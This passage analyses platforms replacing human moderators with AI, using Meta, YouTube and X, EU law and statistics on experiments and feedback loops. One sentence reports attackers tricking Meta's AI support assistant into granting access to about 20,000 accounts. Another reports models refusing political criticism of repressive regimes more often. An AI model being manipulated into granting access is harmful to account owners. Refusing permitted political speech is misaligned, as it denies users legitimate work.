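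Platforms can keep the benefits of a push and limit the lock-in by capping the number of extra views, as heating's view targets do, and marking those views in the log so that engineers can leave them out of popularity counts. If staff push a singer's video to the singer's fans, a high share of them will like it, and the recommender will overestimate its appeal to everyone else. Showing it to a random sample of users gives a fairer estimate, but more of the viewers won't care for the video. If curators can't tell which of ten songs deserves the last place on a playlist, they can give each song a week in that place.

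## Deciding how much human review to keep

Reviewers make mistakes, but it is useful to compare their results with what happens without them. Platforms have removed people from recommendation or moderation several times, but none of these cases isolates the effect of removing them, because the companies always changed something else at about the same time.

### Facebook's Trending Topics

Trending Topics, launched in 2014, was a box beside the Facebook feed that listed popular news subjects. Software proposed the subjects, and contract journalists, called curators, approved them and wrote the summaries. Curators could also add or block subjects. In May 2016 the technology site Gizmodo quoted former curators who said colleagues had routinely kept out news popular with conservatives. Facebook investigated and reported that curators had approved conservative and liberal subjects at virtually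 identical rates, though it couldn't rule out isolated bias. The similar rates are some evidence against bias, but the subjects rejected on one side may have been more newsworthy than those rejected on the other.

On 26 August 2016 Facebook dismissed the curators, 15 to 18 people by Quartz's count. Within three days the box promoted a false story that Fox News had fired the presenter Megyn Kelly for supporting Hillary Clinton. Facebook said the subject qualified because enough articles covered it. Staff still checked the software's choices, but mainly to confirm that each subject matched a current news event. Facebook had kept some human review but dropped the editorial judgment that might have caught the hoax.

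Washington Post journalists then watched the box for about three weeks and found five false stories and three seriously inaccurate ones. Nobody had made the same count while the curators were there, and many false stories were circulating because of a presidential election, so the size of the change is unknown. Facebook closed the feature in 2018.

### YouTube in 2020

In March 2020 YouTube sent many reviewers home because of the pandemic and relied more on software. It could either leave more violations up or remove more harmless videos, and it chose to remove more. These are rounded figures from its transparency reports:

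| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos restored on appeal | 41,000 | 160,000 |
| Successful appeals | 25% | 49% |

People appealed just under 3% of removals in both periods, but the share of appeals that succeeded doubled. This is good evidence that the extra removals included many more mistakes. It is weaker evidence of how much human reviewers contribute, because YouTube also accepted lower accuracy from its software, especially on child safety and violent extremism. YouTube limited the harm from mistaken removals by generally not issuing strikes for videos no person had reviewed.

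One benefit was that more than half of the removed videos had no views, according to Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, who spoke to the Financial Times. In September 2020, YouTube began returning more work to human reviewers.

Facebook also lost reviewers that spring, but it acted on fewer posts for suicide and self-harm. Between the same two quarters, the number fell from 1.7 million to 911,000 on Facebook and from 1.3 million to 275,000 on Instagram. The company blamed the shortage of reviewers. Losing reviewers can therefore lead to too many removals or too few, depending on what the platform does with the cases they would have decided.

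Many platforms adopted automated moderation quickly during the pandemic. In *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, York and McSherry (2026) recall arguing at the time that it should be highly transparent. As the title suggests, they no longer expect it to be temporary.

### What X removed from its ranking code

X removed engineers' hand-written rules rather than the people who review posts. In the notes to its January 2026 code, the company wrote that it had eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics", meaning all the signals that engineers had chosen for the model to use and most of the hand-written rules.

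Reports that X dropped most of its manual rules are roughly right about how it predicts users' responses, but they overstate the change to the whole feed. The January code still filtered out posts from blocked accounts and posts containing muted words, lowered the scores of further posts by the same author, and applied a final filter for material such as spam and gore. X's staff still decided how much each predicted action counted. The labels for reply-baiting posts that Mick found in the December code suggest that X still wants ways to correct what the model rewards.

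X hasn't published a comparison of the feed before and after, so outsiders can't tell whether the change helped or harmed users. Six days after the January release, the European Commission extended an existing investigation to cover whether X had properly assessed the risks of its new recommender.

APC's *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* cites a count in which derogatory terms for gay men became 58% more common on X, and those for transgender people 62% more common, after Elon Musk took over in 2022 and cut safety staff. These increases came before the 2026 code, so they can't be attributed to it. The staff cuts can't explain them entirely either, because X also reinstated suspended accounts and began selling verification.

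### Meta's move to AI review

Meta's change is meant to last, and it has moved faster than the company first suggested.

On 19 March 2026 Meta (2026) announced that it would use more advanced AI to enforce its rules "over the next few years" and rely less on outside contractors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the new tools were built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. In early tests, according to Meta, they:

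- stopped 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details that no review team had caught;
- found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as reviewers did, with over 60% fewer mistakes;
- helped cut user reports about the most impersonated celebrities by over 80%.

These results are impressive, but they come from problems that are well suited to software. A scam often has a fake web address or an odd pattern of account activity, and few people would defend it as legitimate speech. The results are poor evidence of how well software can judge jokes, political insults or footage of a war.

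According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company compares each model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers and deploys the model only after it consistently beats current methods. Beating current methods is easier than it may sound, because a model can do better than a rushed contract reviewer and still be worse than an expert with time to look into the case.

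Heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), citing a Financial Times investigation, reported that by June language models were handling half of the review requests that people used to handle. Meta planned to raise the share to 90% for certain types of content by the end of the year. Some headlines misreported this as a plan to replace 90% of review staff.

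The Financial Times's sources complained that the rollout was too fast, that the models removed or hid harmless posts, and that Meta lacked adequate measures of the models' performance. Meta rejected the criticism. The sources also thought the company wanted to save billions of dollars to help pay for its AI investments, which Meta denied.

In November, Meta employees gave the *Guardian* a similar account. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* that they described "skeleton teams", some with only half or two-thirds of their former staff. One employee tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed. Staff said the AI often misunderstood nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and that users found it harder than before to get a wrongful removal fixed.

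Meta replied that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10% more actual violations. It added that people could still appeal.

The employees gave no counts, and people whose colleagues are being replaced by a machine may judge it harshly. But they see individual cases that an average hides, and they complained about getting mistakes fixed, which Meta's test didn't measure. Both accounts could be true if the models do better on most posts but worse on difficult ones, and fewer people are left to correct the mistakes.

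### What Meta's published results can settle

Meta publishes its precision, the share of enforcement actions that were correct. In the third quarter of 2025, precision was above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram, according to Particle.news' *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes*. At the end of June 2026, it was around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Precision therefore did not collapse in the first half of 2026, and it may have improved on Instagram. However, these figures end in June, and the employees' accounts appeared in November.

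The share of Facebook views going to posts that violated its rules on nudity and sexual activity fell from 0.10–0.11% in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, and Meta credited language models. The share going to posts that violated the rules on violent and graphic content rose by about a third on Facebook and by half on Instagram, and Meta blamed real-world events. Both explanations are plausible, but Meta hasn't published evidence that would separate the effect of the models from other changes.

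There were plenty of other changes:

- In January 2025 Meta narrowed its enforcement. By early that year it had halved its mistakes, while violent content rose, as Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reported. Much of the improvement therefore came before the new systems, from enforcing less.
- In spring 2026 the company cut about 8,000 jobs and moved another 7,000 employees, according to The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026). A team may be short of people for reasons unrelated to AI moderation.
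- Meta had been using Google's Gemini for moderation and then told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark, as The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reported. Test results for one model may not hold for the other.
- In late 2025 a bug briefly more than doubled the number of false positives, and better training for reviewers changed how they labelled the samples used to measure nudity on Instagram. Meta also planned to use AI in later measurements of how common violations are.

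### What the 13% leaves out

A stricter threshold usually catches more violations but also produces more false positives, as happened at YouTube. If Meta's model finds more violations and makes fewer mistakes, then Meta has done more than make its enforcement stricter or more lenient. Suppose reviewers make 1,000 removals, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong. If "mistakes" means wrongful removals, the model would make 990 right removals and 87 wrong ones, raising precision from 90% to 92%, a real but modest improvement.

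A lower average error rate can also hide a much higher one for one group. Suppose reviewers are equally accurate in every language, and the model makes 20% fewer mistakes than they do in the languages that account for 90% of posts. It could make 50% more mistakes than they do in the remaining languages and still make 13% fewer overall. Meta says that its new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, up from about 80 languages. But a model can process a language without judging posts in it accurately, and Meta hasn't published error rates by language.

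Difficulty matters in the same way. Here are made-up numbers of mistakes on 900 easy posts and 100 hard ones:

| Who decides | Easy posts | Hard posts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People decide everything | 18 | 30 | 48 |
| The model decides everything | 9 | 33 | 42 |
| The model decides easy posts, people decide hard ones | 9 | 30 | 39 |

The model makes about 13% fewer mistakes than people do, but replacing people completely is worse than dividing the work between them and the model. Comparing only the first two rows can't show this.

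Meta's precision figure also does not account for reach. It counts removed items, so a mistake on a post with three potential readers counts as much as one on a post with a million. If reviewers wrongly remove 100 posts that would each have had 1,000 more views, they prevent 100,000 views. If a model wrongly removes 87 posts that would each have had 1,500 more, it makes fewer mistakes but prevents 130,500 views.

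The number of decisions can also grow. If cheaper review lets a platform judge twice as many posts, a 13% lower error rate still means 74% more mistakes in total. The extra decisions may still be worth making because some will prevent harm, but a lower error rate doesn't guarantee that fewer people lose a legitimate post.

Meta trained its models on past decisions by human reviewers, including decisions on appeals. As people decide fewer cases, they produce fewer new labels. If Meta fills the gap with its models' own decisions, a classifier may keep learning its own mistakes, as described earlier. Meta says it monitors every deployed model and can refine it quickly, which would help if people independently check enough of the model's decisions.

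### What European law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act lets online platforms remove content without human review, but requires human involvement when users complain. Article 20 requires platforms, except small companies, to let users complain free of charge for at least six months after a decision. Suitably qualified staff must supervise the handling of complaints. Software can help, but the platform may not decide complaints "solely on the basis of automated means".

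A platform could comply with the Act by having a supervisor approve hundreds of draft replies a day, but the supervisor may have little effect on them, given the experiments in which people deferred to a machine's suggestions. Rejecting an appeal on a classifier score alone, as Meta did in the Al-Shifa case, would be harder to defend under Article 20.

Articles 34 and 35 also require platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce serious risks, such as those to fundamental rights, elections and children, and to consider how their recommenders and moderation systems contribute. They must do so every year and before introducing a function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Replacing most reviewers with language models would seem to qualify. These platforms must also report the accuracy of their automated moderation for each official EU language,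 which partly fills the gap in Meta's figures but doesn't cover languages such as Arabic and Somali.

The Commission has started to enforce these duties. In October 2025 it provisionally found that Facebook and Instagram didn't let people explain themselves or submit evidence when they appealed. It extended the X investigation in January 2026, and in February it provisionally found that TikTok had failed to assess properly how addictive features, including its personalised recommender, could harm users. These actions concern how users can appeal and whether companies assessed risks, but they don't settle how much human supervision of complaints is enough.

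### The Oversight Board's review of language models

The Oversight Board is better placed than most outsiders to test Meta's claims. Its co-chairs responded to the March announcement in *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues). They saw potential benefits, including fewer wrongful removals and less exposure of reviewers to horrific material, but warned that AI still struggles with sarcasm, humour and coded language. They urged Meta to publish its test results for different cultures and conflict zones.

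On 1 October 2026 the Oversight Board opened a research project on the use of language models in content moderation. In *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), the Board asks for evidence on how these models compare with existing classifiers and human reviewers, when a case should go to a person, how well the models handle languages with little training data, and how to audit them. The Board will also draw on early, confidential access to Meta's system. This should make its advice better informed, but readers may be unable to check some of the evidence because the access is confidential.

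A public comment from CyberWell (2026), a non-profit that works against online antisemitism, shows why context is difficult to judge. It describes an AI-generated Instagram video of Hitler dancing at Auschwitz with the text "6 million" and a juice-box emoji, which stands for "Jews" because the words sound alike. A model has to connect the picture, the number and the pun. A human reviewer who doesn't know the code could miss it too, which suggests that both people and models need expertise and context to make these decisions.

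The Board published a different study of language models in July. MLex's *AI systems reinforce political censorship, Meta's Oversight Board says* (2026) reported that models refused requests for political criticism of repressive regimes more than twice as often as requests for criticism of more democratic ones. The study tested what the models would write, so it doesn't show that they would wrongly remove such criticism when moderating, but auditors have good reason to check.

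### Which decisions to automate, share or reserve

A simple rule helps to compare decisions. Let *p* be the chance that the model is wrong, *q* the chance that a reviewer is wrong, *H* the harm from a mistake and *C* the cost of human review, including the harm done by waiting. Human review is worth its cost when

(*p* − *q*) × *H* > *C*

Suppose the model is wrong 5% of the time, a reviewer is wrong 3% of the time and a review costs 0.1 units. If wrongly removing a comment does 1 unit of harm, review saves only 0.02 units and isn't worth it. If wrongly disabling someone's account does 500 units of harm, review saves 10 units. When reviewers defer to the model, their error rate moves towards the model's and the benefit disappears, but the platform still pays for the review.

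| Approach | Decisions it suits | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Automate | Spam, login scams, and copies of images that are illegal in any context | Meta's tests found large gains on scams; context seldom changes the answer |
| Automate first, then have people check | Suspected severe violations that are spreading fast | Simulated takedowns and the Nextdoor trials both found that speed matters a great deal |
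| Share | Hate speech, harassment, satire and news footage | Moderators often disagree with one another, and context can reverse the answer |
| Reserve for people | Disabling accounts, adding political images to a match bank, and changing the rules in a crisis | One mistake can affect a person's whole account or thousands of posts |

The evidence is strongest on speed and weakest on exactly how to divide disputed posts between people and models. Sharing the work helps only if people contribute something the model doesn't. They can do this by judging posts before seeing the model's output, or by reviewing posts that two models classify differently.

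Meta reserves less for people than this table suggests. It promises human involvement in appeals against disabled accounts, but not in every initial decision to disable one. In 2026 the Oversight Board raised concerns about due process in how Meta disables accounts. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes a breach that year in which attackers tricked Meta's AI support assistant into giving them access to accounts they didn't own, affecting about 20,000 Instagram accounts. The breach involved customer support rather than moderation, but it is another reason for caution because it shows that attackers can repeat a trick that works on an automated system until somebody stops it.

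### Deciding in advance what the model may settle

Conditional delegation falls between reviewing every decision and reviewing none. People decide beforehand which kinds of cases they trust the model to handle. The model acts alone in those cases, and everything else goes to a reviewer.

Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*. Participants wrote keyword rules to identify comments on which a toxicity model seemed trustworthy. In a randomised experiment using comments similar to the model's training data and comments from a different source, the researchers found that this approach could improve on the model's own performance. The study shows that the idea is workable, but the participants weren't professional moderators and the rules were simple, so it doesn't show that a large platform could rely on it.

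The main advantage of letting a model decide some cases alone is that people can focus on choosing which cases those are, instead of approving hundreds of verdicts a day. A platform might let the model remove ticket scams in English when its confidence is above 95%, but send suspected hate speech in Somali to someone who speaks the language. A rule based on confidence alone would be risky, because a model can assign high confidence to wrong verdicts in a dialect that was rare in its training data.

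Each permission for the model to act without human review needs its own evidence. If reviewers check 400 of the model's decisions on English ticket scams and find four wrong, the error rate is probably below about 2.5%. If they check only 20 decisions in a smaller language and find none wrong, the true rate could still be as high as 14%. A platform that treated the perfect score as proof would automate first in the language where it has less evidence of the model's accuracy.

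Meta already does something similar when it moves one type of content at a time to AI. But categories such as "hate speech" and "nudity" are broad. A model could pass the test on average and still fail on Arabic slang or breastfeeding photographs, so permission to act alone should cover narrower categories than those in the rulebook. Permission should also expire when the model or the rule changes. Under that policy, the switch from Gemini to Muse Spark would have required new tests before the new model could act alone.

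A wrong permission affects every case it covers, as a wrong entry in a match bank does, so people need to keep checking a random sample of the delegated cases without seeing the model's answer.

The number of cases a platform delegates to a model is a poor guide to how many reviewers it can do without. Suppose 900 easy cases take 30 seconds each and 100 hard ones take five minutes each. The easy cases need 450 minutes and the hard ones 500, so delegating all the easy cases removes 90% of the queue but only 47% of the work. A team cut to half its size would fall behind on the hard cases alone, even if it never checked the model's decisions or had to deal with a sudden crisis.

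Withdrawing a permission is also much easier while the reviewers are still employed. YouTube could reverse course within months because it had reviewers to bring back. A company that has let its reviewers' contracts lapse has to recruit and train replacements first, and until then the model will keep deciding the cases they would review.

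## Measuring whether an intervention helped

Platforms usually judge a change to ranking or moderation with an A/B test, a randomised trial that often lasts only a week or two. They want to know how outcomes would differ if everyone got the change rather than nobody. An A/B test measures that difference only if giving one person the change doesn't affect anyone else, and in a recommender it often does.

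### Why a short test can mislead

If the model retrains weekly and the test lasts five days, the test ends before the model learns from the intervention. Treated users can also influence the control group by sharing posts with friends who are in it. Both groups usually share one model, as in the sleep-reminder experiment.

Suppose an intervention raises harmful views by 4% among treated users, and the shared model passes half of that increase to the control group. If each group would otherwise have had 1,000 harmful views, the treatment group has 1,040 and the control group has 1,020, so the measured increase is about 2%. Adding more users makes this estimate more precise but doesn't correct the error. A full launch might raise harmful views by more than 4%, because the model would then learn from treated users alone.

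Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, use the term "symbiosis bias" for the error that comes from shared training data. They found signs of it in a test on a large commercial recommender that boosted recently published content in some countries but not others. Engagement with recent content rose more in control countries whose viewing habits were similar to those in treated countries. This is a correlation, and countries with similar habits could have followed the same trend without the boost. But such a trend would probably have appeared among the treated countries too, where they found almost no such relationship.

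Li, Wang and Wang (2025) proved in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* that, for a simplified recommender, sharing data can also make the worse of two systems win the test. For example, a "greedy" system always shows the item with the best record so far, so it can get stuck on a mediocre item if a better one had an unlucky start. A second system sometimes tries other items, which loses some clicks but reveals the better ones. If the two share data, the greedy system learns from these trials without losing the clicks, and it wins. After a full launch, the trials stop and the greedy system can get stuck again.

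This matters for interventions that guarantee views to new creators. The treatment group sees more weak videos, while both groups benefit from what the model learns, so a company may wrongly reject the intervention based on the test. Wrongly accepting one is less of a worry, because in the cases that Li, Wang and Wang analysed, the better system still won the test when the worse one explored too much. They suggest watching the average result for all users as the company moves more people to the apparent winner. If the average falls, the apparent winner may be the worse system.

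### Remedies and what they cost

A platform can keep one group's data from affecting the other group through a shared model by giving each group its own model and training data. But a model with less data usually performs worse. If only 1% of users get the treatment, their model will probably perform worse than the control group's even if the intervention does nothing. Brennan and colleagues describe a partial fix in which the platform compares two equally small groups and leaves everyone else out of the analysis. The platform also has to train and store extra models for every test, and large platforms run many tests at once.

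A stricter design divides the creators as well, so that treated viewers see only treated creators. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Isolation*, measured how much this restriction reduces viewing at Snap by running tests with no treatment. When a group of 10% of viewers had access to 10% of creators rather than 70%, they spent 12.3% less time viewing new content from creators they had no connection with. The loss was 29.8% in a group with 2% of viewers and 2% of creators. Effects on the whole feed were about a tenth as large, but these experiments are usually about new content.

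Having more creators on the platform doesn't necessarily solve this. If a few items suit a viewer far better than the rest, the expected loss in quality from keeping a share *p* of the items approaches

1 − *p*^(1/*α*)

where a smaller *α* means that the best matches stand out more. With *α* = 10, keeping a tenth of the items costs about 21%, whether the platform started with a million items or a billion. If the best matches stand out less, the loss shrinks as the platform grows.

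Randomising whole clusters, such as countries or groups of people with similar tastes, reduces leaks without dividing the data, but it makes the test less precise. If a million users fall into 100 clusters of 10,000, and outcomes within a cluster have a correlation of just 0.01, the test is about as precise as one with 9,900 independent users. Some leaks between clusters also remain, as the country test showed. Switching everyone back and forth between the old and new systems avoids having two groups at once, but what a model learns in one period carries over into the next.

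Following up with users after the intervention ends takes fewer resources. It can reveal lasting effects, as it did for the sleep reminders, but analysts must keep a record of who was in each group and prevent later tests from interfering with the comparison. A long-term control group of, say, 1% of users can reveal effects that build up over months. However, if the intervention protects people, the platform knowingly leaves that 1% unprotected. The intervention also still influences those users' feeds through the shared model, unless they have their own model.

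Outsiders can seldom run these tests. Krauth (2022), in *The Dynamics of Recommender Systems*, points out that experiments on large platforms may need several engineering teams and can reduce revenue, and that access to the data is mostly limited to company researchers. Outsiders can instead set up audit accounts, automated accounts that imitate users.

In *User-Side Interventions Reduce Harmful Content Exposure in Algorithmic Feeds*, Li, Chhabra and Wojcieszak ran 18,000 simulated users on YouTube, with viewing histories that were 0%, 25% or 50% harmful. Each simulated user then chose videos over 30 rounds. For some, a tool moved harmful videos to the bottom of the list or replaced them before the simulated user chose. The researchers recorded YouTube's recommendations before the tool altered them, so they could tell whether the tool changed what YouTube recommended or only hid parts of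 it. In one comparison, the harmful share of recommendations rose by 0.6 percentage points without the tool and fell by 0.9 points when the tool moved harmful videos down. Replacing videos worked less consistently, and the benefits were mostly on the homepage.

This is good evidence that an intervention can change later recommendations, but the simulated users followed a script. Audit accounts can't show how real people would respond or how much harmful content real people see.

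### Choosing what to count

| Measure | What it shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Items removed | How much enforcement took place | It rises with more violations, better detection or more mistakes |
| Prevalence, the share of all views that go to rule-breaking content | How much of what people see breaks the rules | It falls if the platform narrows its rules, and it hides who sees the harm |
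| Views before action | How much exposure a delay allowed | It leaves out violations that nobody caught |
| Overturn rate | How often a second review reverses the first | It depends on which decisions get a second review |

Removal counts are hard to interpret because they don't measure how many people saw the content. According to figures that Li, Chhabra and Wojcieszak cite, YouTube removed about 7.1 million videos for child safety and 260,000 for hate speech between July and September 2025. The first number is about 27 times the second, but many of the child safety videos may have had few views, so people didn't necessarily see 27 times as much content that endangered children.

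Prevalence, the share of views that go to bad posts, comes closer to measuring whether an intervention helped. A platform estimates it by drawing a random sample of views and checking how many were of bad posts. But a prevalence of 0.1% could mean that everyone sees one bad post in a thousand, or that 1% of users see one in ten and everyone else sees none. The platform should therefore also report how exposure varies among users.

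Detecting a small change in prevalence takes a very large sample. For an 80% chance of detecting a 4% change from a prevalence of 0.1%, at the usual 5% significance level, a test needs nearly 10 million labelled views in each group. Labelling one group's views would take a moderator who checks 400 items a day about 24,000 days. If leaks halve the measured effect, the test needs four times as many views. Software therefore has to do most of the labelling, and it shouldn't be the same classifier that chose which posts to demote, because harmful posts which that classifier misses would be neither demoted nor counted.

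Reports of views before action should include the total as well as the median. If a platform removes 90 posts after 100 views each and 10 posts after 50,000 each, the median is 100 views but the total is 509,000.

The overturn rate is the easiest of the four to misread. In this example, reviewers make 10,000 first decisions, and 1,000 of them get a second review that is always right:

| Situation | Wrong first decisions | How the platform picks cases for re-review | Decisions reversed | Overturn rate |
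|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | At random | 100 | 10% |
| First decisions get worse | 2,000 | At random | 200 | 20% |
| Selection improves | 1,000 | Software looks for likely errors | 200 | 20% |
| First decisions and selection both improve | 800 | Software looks for likely errors | 300 | 30% |

The overturn rate triples in the last row even though reviewers made fewer mistakes. Cross-check's overturn rates of 30% to 90% came from selected cases, so they don't measure how accurate Meta's first decisions were overall. A platform can distinguish reviewer mistakes from the effect of case selection by also re-reviewing a random sample of decisions, including decisions to leave posts up.

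### The dispute over Meta's 2020 election experiments

Even a large randomised experiment is hard to interpret if the platform changes what the control group gets. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) studied Facebook and Instagram users around the 2020 US election. From 24 September to 23 December, some consenting users saw posts in reverse chronological order, while a control group kept the usual algorithmic feed.

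According to a summary by IDDP (2023), a research institute at George Washington University, people with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content on both. On Facebook, the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed. The study concluded that social media algorithms may not be the root cause of problems such as growing polarisation.

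In their 2024 letter to *Science*, *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues objected that the control feed wasn't Facebook's normal one. During the experiment, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes, emergency measures meant partly to limit false claims of voter fraud. The 2023 paper didn't report these changes. In a separate dataset, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views was about 24% lower from 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021 than in the surrounding months.

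A rough calculation shows how much the emergency measures could have affected the result. If the share of untrustworthy content in the chronological feed is set to 100, the share in the algorithmic feed is 59.1, a gap of 40.9%. If the measures cut the algorithmic figure by 24% throughout the experiment, it would have been 77.8 without them, and the gap would have been 22%. If they had that effect only from 3 November, for 51 of the experiment's 91 days, the gap would have been about 32%. In both cases the algorithmic feed would still have shown less untrustworthy content than the chronological one, so the critique weakens the claim about the size of the difference more than the claim about its direction.

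The 24% figure is uncertain. Bagchi and colleagues classified news outlets, while the experiment counted posts from users with two or more reports against them. They note that the periods don't match exactly and that a surge of election misinformation may have hidden part of the measures' effect.

*We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes 12 of the 63 measures, using a leaked congressional memo that Jackson helped write. Facebook withdrew several of them around the start of December and restored them after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January. The withdrawn measures can't easily explain a drop that lasted through December, although others may have stayed in place.

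The researchers stand by their process and results, Jackson reports, and say they had warned that the findings were more nuanced than Meta suggested. They acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. Random assignment still makes the comparison between the two feeds fair for that period, but it can't show how the chronological feed would compare with Facebook's algorithm in an ordinary month. It also can't show what would happen if everyone switched, because people with the chronological feed still saw posts from friends whose feeds were algorithmic.

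Meta could have prevented much of this dispute by publishing a dated list of its ranking changes. Researchers commonly register their plans before an experiment, but platforms have no similar practice for algorithm changes.

### Correcting the training data with CAFL

Engineers can try to remove the loop's influence from the data instead of redesigning the test. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022) proposes causal adjustment for feedback loops (CAFL). It is meant to estimate how users would respond to an item if the system had shown it for reasons unrelated to their past behaviour.

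In their model, past ratings affect new recommendations only through the system's estimates of users' tastes. Adjusting for the probability of each recommendation given those estimates is therefore enough to break the feedback loop.

The basic correction weights each response by 1/*p*, where *p* is the probability that the system would show that item to that user, given its estimates at the time. Suppose a recommender shows a user dramas 80% of the time and science fiction 20%. After 100 recommendations, the log has 80 responses to dramas, each weighted 1.25, and 20 to science fiction, each weighted 5. Both genres then count as 100 responses, as if the system had shown them equally often.

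This fails when *p* is zero, because the weight would be infinite. Many recommenders never show a user the same item twice, so *p* drops to zero after the first showing. CAFL handles this by borrowing information from times when the item could appear. In the simplest case, the system makes one recommendation at a time and never repeats one. If there are *N* possible pairs of user and item, and the system has made *t* recommendations so far, the response to recommendation number *s* gets a weight proportional to

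[(*t* − *s*) + (*N* − *t*) / (*N* − *s* + 1) × 1/*p*] / (*N* − *s*)

Suppose there are ten possible pairs and the system has made five recommendations so far. If it chose the first pair at random, *p* was 0.1 and that pair's weight is exactly 1. If it favoured that pair and *p* was 0.4, the weight is 0.58. If the pair was an unlikely choice, with *p* = 0.05, the weight is 1.56. As the system recommends more of the remaining pairs, all the weights move towards 1 because there is less unseen data to correct for.

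CAFL's guarantee depends on three assumptions:

- Showing an item to one user doesn't change how anyone responds to other recommendations made at the same time.
- A user's response to an item doesn't depend on when the system shows it.
- Every item has some chance of reaching every user at some point.

The assumptions needed to measure an intervention's effect are hard to meet in social feeds. Friends react to each other's likes, news goes stale, and a feed that always shows the highest-scoring posts gives many others no chance of appearing. Krauth and colleagues suggest handling changing tastes with a model that includes time, but that model would also have to be correct.

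In simulations, CAFL predicted ratings better than an uncorrected recommender. On one benchmark with 3,000 users and 1,000 items, its mean squared error was 1.818, compared with 2.001 without correction and 1.896 for the best earlier method. CAFL also made users' recommendations less alike in a simulation based on film ratings, but more alike in one based on Chaney and colleagues' simulation. Training on randomly chosen items also made them more alike in the second simulation, which suggests that the feedback loop wasn't causing the similarity there.

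Manual overrides can distort the measurement in ways that better predictions can't fix. Suppose the model gave a video a 1% chance of appearing, but staff forced it into a user's feed. If the log records the probability *p* as 0.01, the basic correction counts the response 100 times, but it should count once because the true probability was 1. Correcting *p* still isn't enough if staff chose the user for a reason missing from the model's data, such as being a fan of the singer in the video.

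*Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (2025) simulates how such hidden reasons can harm recommendations. One day's model used a piece of information that the next day's model lacked. The new model therefore drew wrong estimates from the log, chose the wrong items for some users and got fewer clicks. The problem disappeared a day later because the model trained only on the previous day's data. It persisted in an A/B test where both groups' models trained on a shared log. Separate logs fixed it but left each model with less data.

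Nian Si later proposed another method, which uses weights to correct A/B tests. As Brennan and colleagues explain, each group's model gives less weight to data from the other group if the model itself was unlikely to have made the same recommendation. This requires engineers to estimate how likely each system was to recommend each item, which may be difficult in practice.

### Moderation as a control problem

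CAFL corrects what the recommender learns, while *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* (September 2026) aims to choose better interventions. It treats moderation somewhat like a thermostat, which measures the temperature, compares it with a target and adjusts the heating.

The *state* is what the moderator measures at each step. In the study it has three parts, which are the total harmfulness of posts, the number of posts and the engagement they receive. The *reference* is the target for each. The researchers set the targets for activity and engagement at their averages without moderation, and set a much lower target for harmfulness. The *loss* measures how far the platform is from its targets:

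loss = Σ *w*(*ŝ* − *r*)² + *w*ₚ × (penalties for disproportionate actions)

Here *ŝ* is the predicted value of each part of the state, *r* is its target and *w* is its importance. The last term discourages punishments that don't fit the offence. For example, removal suits posts with a harmfulness score from 0.6 to 0.8, and a ban suits those with a score from 0.8 to 1. Removing a post with a score of 0.5 adds a penalty of 0.1² = 0.01, while banning its author adds 0.3² = 0.09.

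The *planning horizon* is how far ahead the moderator looks when choosing an action. Both controllers look 50 steps ahead. The model predictive controller estimates the consequences of each action over those steps and chooses the action with the lowest predicted loss. At the next step, it measures the platform again and makes new predictions. The PID controller responds to the current gap from the target, the accumulated past gaps and how fast the gap is changing.

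The researchers simulated 10,000 users for 100 steps, under ordinary conditions and during a temporary surge of harmful posts. They repeated each experiment ten times. A lower loss is better:

| Strategy | Loss, ordinary conditions | Loss, surge | Actions per run, surge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No moderation | 0.621 | 1.565 | 0 |
| Remove posts above a fixed score | 0.677 | 1.298 | 54,778 |
| Remove posts above a score that adapts | 0.625 | 1.310 | 54,154 |
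| Match the action to the post's severity | 0.315 | 1.241 | 60,548 |
| Predictive controller | 0.080 | 0.912 | 116,312 |
| PID controller | 0.065 | 0.661 | 112,256 |

The two controllers did best partly because they relied more on mild actions. Under ordinary conditions, the predictive controller never banned anyone. Looking ahead changed the choice of actions substantially, but looking further ahead made relatively little difference.

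The comparison favours the controllers, though, because they chose actions to minimise the same loss that the researchers used to score every strategy, while the other strategies pursued simpler goals. Removing posts above a fixed score did worse than doing nothing under ordinary conditions, but that result depends on weighting activity and engagement as heavily as harmfulness. The engagement target also includes engagement with harmful posts, which a platform may not want to preserve.

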